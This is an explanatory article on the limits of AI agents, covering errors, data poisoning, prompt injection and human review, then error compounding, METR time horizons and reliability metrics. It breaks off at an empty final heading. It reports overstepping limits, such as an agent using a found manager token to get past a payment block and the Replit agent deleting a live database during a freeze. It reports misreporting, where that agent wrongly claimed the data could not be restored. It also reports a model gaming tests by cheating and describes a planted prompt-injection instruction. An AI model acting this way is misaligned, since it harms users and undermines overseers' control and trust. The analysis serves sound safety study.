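# Errors, data poisoning, manipulation and human review as limits on AI agents

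## What an AI agent is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a code shell or a database. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can edit files, send email, move money and change records. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer customers and file expense claims. Agents make mistakes, and attackers can corrupt the material that an agent learns from or looks up. Attackers can also steer an agent during a task by planting text in what it reads. People therefore still check much of what agents do, which reduces the time that agents save.

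Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of system built on a language model, workflows and agents, in its developers' guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024). In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. This freedom lets an agent handle tasks that nobody scripted, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do.

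### The loop, followed through one refund

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has tools to look up orders, search the shop's policies, issue refunds and send email. The agent's model runs inside a harness, an ordinary program that feeds the model its input and carries out its requests. In each step, the agent takes one action and reads the result. This task might take four steps.

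1. The harness sends the model the shop's standing instructions, a list of the tools and the customer's message. The model responds with a request to look up order 4417. The harness runs the look-up, which returns a kettle at $60 and a toaster at $45, delivered nine days ago.
2. With the order now in its input, the model requests a search of the policies on damaged goods. The search returns a paragraph: full refund within 30 days, but a manager must approve anything above $120.
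3. The model requests a refund of $60 to the customer's card, and the payment system returns a confirmation number.
4. The model requests an email telling the customer that the money is on its way, and the mail system reports success.

The model then writes a short closing note without a tool request, and the harness ends the run (one complete attempt at a task).

The model never touches the payment system. It writes a request, and the harness executes it. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the same arrangement in coding agents, where nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, and the tool's output becomes the model's next input. A person or another program can therefore intervene between the request and its execution. The loop is also vulnerable, because the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the policy paragraph all reach the model as text, and the model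 relies largely on its training to distinguish the shop's instructions from a sentence written by a stranger.

### Four ways the refund can go wrong

The simplest failure is an ordinary error. The agent refunds $105, the price of the whole order, when only the kettle broke, even though nobody attacked it and the policy page was right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks and found that wrong amounts were the most common breach of the rules, ahead of unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. An agent can also handle the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the same team wrote, gives the example of an airline's agent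 that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. A shop therefore can't assume from one good test run that the next will go well.

Corrupted knowledge is harder to spot, because every step follows correctly from what the agent read. For example, a refund policy page may be wrong because an intruder edited it to promise refunds on anything bought in the last ten years, or because an employee forgot to take down last year's terms. A log of the run would look normal, since the agent looked up a rule and applied it. As long as the page stays up, the agent will give the same wrong refund to every customer who asks. The model itself can also be corrupted, if someone planted material in its training data (data poisoning).

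Manipulation happens while the agent works. The customer attaches a text file along with the photograph of the kettle, and the file contains an instruction for support systems to refund this account $120, the most allowed without a manager's approval, without further checks. The attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, succeeds if the model obeys. Manipulation can overlap with corruption, since a doctored policy page can contain a false fact, an instruction, or both. As a rough test, planted text is corruption if it misinforms the agent and manipulation if it tells the agent what to do.

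An agent can also understand its task and still exceed its authority. Suppose the kettle cost $140. The agent reads the policy correctly and tries to issue the refund, but the payment tool refuses because no manager has approved it. The agent then finds a manager's access token in a configuration file and uses it to issue the refund. The shop does owe the customer $140, but the agent didn't have permission to pay it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, calls this overeager behaviour and includes using a credential the agent found among its examples. Anthropic's engineers find such actions tricky to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user allowed. They list a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a separate danger. The consequences of exceeding authority can be much more serious than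 an unapproved refund. Anthropic has since assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

All of these can end in the same wrong payment, but they need different fixes. A more accurate model will get the sum right and still apply a false policy page. Restricting who can edit the policy page does nothing about the manager's token. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for evidence on the security of agents, it divided the risks more coarsely into adversarial attacks, deliberately placed backdoors (misbehaviour that a hidden trigger switches on) and harm from models that nobody has compromised. Researchers at Princeton University expected most replies to focus on attacks and backdoors, and wrote theirs about uncompromised models.

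### Where a person can step in

In human review, a person checks an agent's plan, action or output before it takes effect. What the reviewer can catch depends heavily on the stage at which they check.

A clerk who reviews the plan sees something like "look up the order, check the policy, refund if eligible, write to the customer". The clerk can tell from this whether the agent has misread the complaint, but cannot catch the $105 or the borrowed token, because the amount is not set until the third step and the payment tool has not yet refused anything. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can edit and approve the whole plan before the agent acts, and can still interrupt later. Anthropic reports that users mostly want to exercise their judgement at the level of the plan.

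A person can review each action before it is carried out. The harness shows a permission prompt ("refund $105 to this card?") and waits for an answer. In Anthropic's apps, users can set each kind of action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked, so an agent may read a calendar but must ask before it sends an invitation. A clerk who compares the request with the order can catch the wrong amount and the planted $120. She will not catch the corrupted policy if she checks the request against the same page that the agent read. A task with dozens of actions also produces dozens of prompts, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that since August 2026 an automated classifier has reviewed actions in place of a person by default on several subscription plans, and that manual approval returns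 after repeated blocks.

Reviewing finished output works well when the output is a draft. A programmer can read an agent's changes before they enter the product, and reject them. But when an agent issues a refund, the money has left by the time the clerk reads the closing note, so she can only audit it. The shop would have to hold the refund and the email in a queue for her to review them before they go out.

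### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds software from a user's description, a practice that users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days of July 2025 building an application this way. He declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent then deleted his live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced messages conceding that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" at empty query results. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he tried a rollback and it worked. A day later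 he posted that the agent had broken the freeze again.

Most of this comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact in a post that NDTV reproduced, and called the deletion unacceptable. The agent's account of its motives deserves little weight. A language model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible explanation, and this agent was wrong about the rollback. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described it.

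The deletion is best classed as exceeded authority. Nothing suggests an attacker or a tampered source, and the agent had clear orders not to change anything. The freeze covered both test data and live data, so the agent overstepped even if it mistook live records for test records. It may have done so, because Replit at that time kept both in a single database, which Lemkin himself had not realised. Anthropic would class that as an honest mistake, where an agent misjudges how far the damage from an action will reach. If the freeze order had dropped out of the model's input after days of work, "ordinary error" would be the better label for the deletion. The false statement about the rollback was an ordinary error however the deletion is classed.

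Lemkin had asked for review. SFist (2025) reported that his instructions included one to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But that review step existed only as text addressed to the model, and the harness executed the deletion without waiting for him. A permission prompt enforced by the harness would have halted the run until he answered. He had just declared a freeze, so he had every reason to refuse, but he was working without a developer and might not have recognised what the command would do. Reviewing a plan would probably have missed the deletion, which by the agent's account followed an unexpected result midway through the work. Lemkin inspected the result too late to prevent the deletion, and his inspection was enough only because Replit could reverse the damage.

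Replit's main remedy was to separate test databases from live ones and confine the agent to the test side by default, which involved no human reviewer. It also improved the restore function and promised a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but objected that users still could not enforce a true freeze.

A similar case in April 2026 involved a newer model and had a worse outcome. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental firms. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting provider's interface let a single call erase the data and its backups without confirmation. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

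### Assistance, automation and the argument

Lemkin thought he had the final say, but he did not. Rabanser and colleagues base one of their recommendations on whether a person has it. In assistance, which they call "augmentation", a person approves the agent's work before anything takes effect. For example, the agent drafts a refund and a clerk releases it. In automation, the agent's output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In their view, coding assistants are widely used despite being far from perfectly reliable because people check their work.

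A product's label does not settle whether a user has assistance or automation. A clerk who approves every prompt without reading it has turned assistance into automation, even if nobody decided to. How often that happens matters a great deal, but researchers have hardly measured how agents and people work together on tasks with many steps, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *New Paper*, a summary of the research for general readers.

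The case for treating these weaknesses as limits on agents runs as follows.

1. Agents err often enough to matter on long tasks.
2. They cannot reliably say which of their runs went wrong.
3. Outsiders who control what agents learn or read can choose the errors.
4. Human review catches enough of what remains.

Therefore agents need review if people are to use them safely, and review limits their autonomy and scale.

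An agent that often makes errors would not need a person to check every step if it could flag its doubtful refunds, because the shop could send only those to a clerk. If the agent cannot tell its good runs from its bad ones, the clerk must check every refund or a random sample. Planted text makes a random sample unreliable, because an attacker picks a refund that pays and repeats it. Accidental errors are more scattered, and many cost little. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agents, worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage, and this difference seems a good reason to. If clerks have to read every refund, the shop can process only as many as they can read, however fast the agent works.

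Three of the claims are that agents are risky, while the fourth is that human review can make them safe. If reviewers turn out to miss a great deal, reviewed agents would be unsafe too.

The argument could also fail at its first step, if accuracy rises so far that nobody minds the remaining errors. Rabanser and colleagues consider this objection to their own view and reject it for high-stakes autonomous work, though they acknowledge that it remains to be seen.

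My own doubt, if a reference work may put it impersonally, attaches to the word "need".

Some safeguards don't need a reviewer. Replit's separate databases are one, and a payment system that blocks any refund above the price of the order is another. That rule stops the planted $120 payment whatever the agent has read and however tired the clerk is. It does not stop a $105 refund for a $60 kettle, because the whole order did cost $105. Hard limits like these leave fewer kinds of error for a person to catch, and the fewer they leave, the weaker the case that the need for human review must limit agents.

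## How errors add up over long tasks

The refund in the previous section took four steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete all four without a mistake about 96% of the time. With the same accuracy per step, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

### From one step to many

This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance p of going right, that the result of one step has no bearing on the next, and that a single mistake ruins the run. The chance that n steps all go right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so:

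n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate ten times as long. But requiring a higher success rate makes that task much shorter. An agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time can succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of ten steps or fewer.

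Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, attribute similar assumptions to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who used them in slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before). Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Progress can then seem to stall on short tests while agents become much more useful for long tasks.

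The formula is hard to apply to real agents because their steps differ so much. An agent may look up an order in one step and rewrite a whole file in the next. Researchers who want to compare agents on long tasks need a measure of length other than the number of steps.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for the tasks a model completes with 50% success. A four-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, which may be much less.

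According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people with relevant expertise on each task and has each agent attempt each task around eight times. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

Most of the tasks involve software or research, and a program can score all of them. None requires the agent to deal with other agents, and the limits on resources are loose. An office job that depends on colleagues and has no automatic check could be much harder for an agent than one of these tasks that takes a person the same amount of time.

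### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the reasoning behind p^n to METR's measure of task length, the minutes a human needs to do the task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, however far into the task it is. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, as a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

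Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, the best AI model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its ratio was about 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later AI models fit less well. The first two rows below use METR's original task suite, and the third uses its newer one.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon that the half-life model predicts | METR's 80% horizon |
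|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the half-life model's prediction missed for Opus 4.5. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) put the lower end of the error range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes, and the METR researcher writing there could not tell whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even from 1 hour 49 minutes, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still too long.

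Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant failure rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026) persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of reaching length t without failing is exp(−(t/λ)^k). λ sets the overall level of risk, and k sets how the risk changes as a task goes on. At k = 1 the curve is Ord's half-life model, and below 1 the risk of failing at any given moment falls as the task continues. Hamilton estimated k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

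With k at 0.6, the Weibull curve gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 but still too long. Ord found that model's results puzzling too. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, and the Weibull curve gives about 15 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that their 99% horizons can differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A shop that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised would want to know the 99% horizon, but it can't get a precise estimate from METR's data.

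### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Differences between tasks can produce a falling curve of this shape even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the risk of failure stays constant within each task. The average success rate then reaches 50% at 2.6 hours and 80% at 38 minutes, where the half-life model predicts 50 minutes. On ten-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 25% of the time, where the half-life model predicts 7%. Nearly all of these successes are on easy tasks, because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length.

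Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) works out the general case in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's curve falls gently enough, it is compatible with a risk that declines, stays constant or rises during a task, provided that tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks of a given length differ in difficulty for an agent. If they were all equally hard, the chance of succeeding twice would be the square of the chance of succeeding once. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the two chances would be equal. METR's data lie between these extremes. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that an agent's runs of one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about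 60% if the runs were independent. Much of an agent's failure on METR's tasks therefore seems to come from particular tasks that are too hard for it, rather than from chance failures spread evenly over all tasks.

Once Zhao allowed for such differences, no model showed clear evidence of a risk that falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising risk, but they could equally mean that human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an agent. In the newer data, the signs of a rising risk disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao is the sole author and discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, so the results need independent checking. The conclusion that the curve alone cannot show what happens within a task rests on older, well-known mathematics.

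Differences between tasks also cast doubt on METR's 80% horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled each task's difficulty separately from its length, which shifted the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. According to a reply to Moss's post, apparently from someone at METR, METR reads the 80% figure from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure. The 27-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 therefore depends on the shape of that curve. The half-life model does not match the curve, but it could still hold for individual tasks.

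### The latest horizons and their doubts

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Mythos Preview as having the longest time horizons, at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The first figure is a lower bound because METR has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

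The 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, depends almost entirely on how one scores cheating, meaning attempts to pass a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with an error range from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged the model partly by other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend, and did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals.

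METR appears not to have published a time horizon for any later model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's newer model, but that figure is not comparable with METR's hours because it covers a different set of tasks and the model could not write out its reasoning first.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) switched to its newer task suite in January, its horizon estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The kind of task matters far more. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks.

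Horizons are still growing despite these doubts. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and on the newer suite METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The growth rate affects how soon agents might become too accurate for their errors to matter. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes a task half the time needs a horizon about 69 times longer to complete it 99% of the time. That would take roughly six doublings, or a little over two years at the faster pace. It would take longer if the Weibull curve is more accurate. Moss also found that four different growth curves fit METR's past data equally well but give different forecasts, so the future pace is uncertain.

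### When an agent can repair its mistakes

In the formula, any mistake makes the whole task fail, but a coding agent often sees a test fail, finds the cause and fixes it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and fixes 90% of these errors before they do harm. Lasting errors then occur on only 0.1% of steps, and the longest task the agent can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

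Hamilton compares agents to large animals. A whale has vastly more cells than a mouse and lives much longer, so it ought to get far more cancer. It doesn't, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Ord suspected that people also correct their errors, because their success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. He also warned that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

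The benefit of repair depends on what the agent can see and what it can undo. The refund agent might reread its request, notice the $105 and correct it to $60 before the payment goes out. Noticing the mistake helps much less once the customer has the money. If nothing in the order or the policy shows that a figure is wrong, the agent has no reason to check it again.

### Voting on every step

A more systematic approach is to ask a model for each step several times and use the answer it gives most often. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that was asked only once per move and averaged one error per thousand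 would have practically no chance of getting every move right.

Their system makes a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call gives the model only the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because the researchers found that these were more often wrong.

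If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on a single alternative, the right answer wins with this probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The chance of even one mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. In the actual run, the system used a three-vote lead and solved the puzzle without an error.

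The formula holds only if votes go wrong independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this on a random sample of 10,000 steps and found no step on which two separate runs both failed. Over the full million steps, however, some moves were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a particular question, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

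The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counts as a step. A few lines of text describe the whole situation, and each position has one right move, so a program can easily check whether two answers agree. Some office work is similar, such as copying fields from thousands of identical forms, but handling a customer dispute about a broken kettle is not, because two good replies may be worded very differently. Voting also gives no protection when every copy of the model reads the same false policy page.

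Voting on larger pieces of work helps less. Sinha and colleagues used majority voting on a task of adding numbers and found only marginal gains in the length of task that models could complete. A possible reason is that, in Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the expected cost of their method grows exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers.

### When past mistakes cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues also found that the formula can be too optimistic. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.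 Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption that p is constant.

Part of the decline might come from the growing length of the text the model has to read. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of past turns to include wrong totals at different rates, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were almost perfect, but even they did worse the more errors the record contained, although its length was the same. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

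Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected by earlier errors. Qwen3's "thinking" versions kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the input helped the other models, and Meyerson and colleagues' system does much the same by showing the model only the current position on each call. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

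Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. By the basic formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. These are 2025 models, and many current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem than it was. But Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic tests, including one in which an agent shops on a simulated website. An agent's mistakes there can also change its environment, for example by putting the wrong item in a basket, and however much the agent reasons, its next step starts from that changed state.

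### Damage to documents over repeated edits

Errors in documents carry forward in the same way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens when a user repeatedly gives a language model the same document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and program code.

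To detect damage without paying experts to check every edit, the researchers used edits that come in reversible pairs. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. Ten such round trips make 20 edits. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the substance of the final document with that of the original. It treats 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g, but deducts many points if 200 g becomes 800 g.

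All 19 models tested damaged the documents. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost only 3% to 6% of the score after two edits, so a short trial would have made them look safe. After 20 edits, they had lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all models was about 50%. In runs of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% of the original, and the damage was still growing, though more slowly.

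About 80% of all damage came from rare critical failures, defined as round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but Laban and colleagues counted 55%. As with METR's tasks, some documents and edits are probably much harder than others, so p^n underestimates success on long runs when p is measured at the first step.

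The damage varied greatly between fields. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the score in only 11 of the 52 fields. Damage also increased with document length. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the score for documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and 60% for documents of about 10,000.

Self-conditioning on a conversation cannot explain these results, because each edit took place in a fresh session. The model received the damaged document as if it were the original and had nothing to compare it with. The main experiment gave the models no tools, so they were not agents in the sense used here. When the researchers let four GPT models read files, write files and run code, the models scored six points lower on average than they had without tools. The researchers used a basic harness and avoided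 tasks that a short program could do, so a better system might well reverse that result. An agent that saved the original and compared it with the new version after each edit could catch many of the losses.

The scores are improving quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, kept 15% of the score, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 72%. But the remaining damage may be harder to notice, because weaker models mostly delete content, whereas the best ones mostly alter it. For example, a ledger can come back with every entry in place and some of the amounts wrong.

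## Whether an agent succeeds every time and knows when it has failed

A ledger with a few wrong amounts does little harm if its owner knows to check that ledger. The owner can't learn this from an agent's average success rate, which only gives the share of runs that fail. The failures could always be on the same few tasks, or they could occur at random on any task.

### Two agents that both average 90%

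Suppose a shop tests two refund agents, and each succeeds on 90% of runs. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday.

Researchers can tell such agents apart by running each task several times. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A test's overall score is the average over its tasks. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a task where the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 for a task where it succeeds half the time.

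| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Which agent is more useful depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. A programmer whose tests reliably reject bad code would prefer the erratic agent, because she can rerun it until the tests pass. The shop has no such test and pays each refund once, so it would prefer the steady agent. If the steady agent fails only on orders paid with two cards, the shop can send those orders to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, because no such rule would catch its failures.

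### The Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that equipment fails rarely, mildly and in foreseeable ways. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics designed to be independent of accuracy. They leave out deliberate attacks.

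Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and a program compares its short answer with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and a program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

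The protocol calls for five runs of every task. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Runs can still differ, because rounding errors in the computation depend on what else the provider's servers are processing.

Consistency has three equally weighted parts. Outcome consistency is defined above. Trajectory consistency compares the mix and order of actions across runs of a task. Resource consistency measures how much runs vary in time, cost and number of calls. In an example from the paper, a data-analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make it hard to budget for even if both answers were right.

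The researchers measure robustness by changing the conditions and dividing the agent's new accuracy by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. They use three kinds of change. They reword the instructions, alter the format of what the tools return so that "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" or a field is renamed, and make some tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error.

To measure predictability, the researchers show the agent the record of its run after it has finished and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded.

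To measure safety, a language model reads the record and looks for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. Each run that does contain one receives a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The safety score is then:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × their average weight)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

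### Consistency in practice

The team publishes current scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency runs from 0.55 to 0.87. The first version of the paper gave lower figures because its formula mistakenly scored a task as 0 unless all its runs agreed, an error corrected in the final version.

On the airline tasks, one can convert a consistency score into a count of tasks with mixed results. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. The scores seem to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks instead of five, because 62 successes in 78 runs give 79.5%, while no whole number of successes in 130 runs does. With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if all the results agree and 1/9 if one differs from the other two. Outcome consistency would therefore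 be 0.829 if five tasks had mixed results and the other 21 were unanimous.

GPT-5.5 must then have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 of the tasks (a pass^3 of around 70%) and at least once on 23 or 24 (a pass@3 of around 90%). An airline that saw it succeed once on 23 of these tasks could easily overestimate how many it can complete reliably.

High consistency doesn't mean an agent performs well. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the older model succeeded on only 20.5% of runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.761, not far below GPT-5.5's. By the same arithmetic, it failed every run on at least 16 of the 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that large models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Repeated failure on the same tasks must also explain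 some of the small models' consistency.

Most agents are less consistent on GAIA, which gives them more freedom than the airline tasks do. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score, which includes actions and resources, is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to its *Agent* page from Princeton. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order.

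### Reworded requests, broken tools and broken rules

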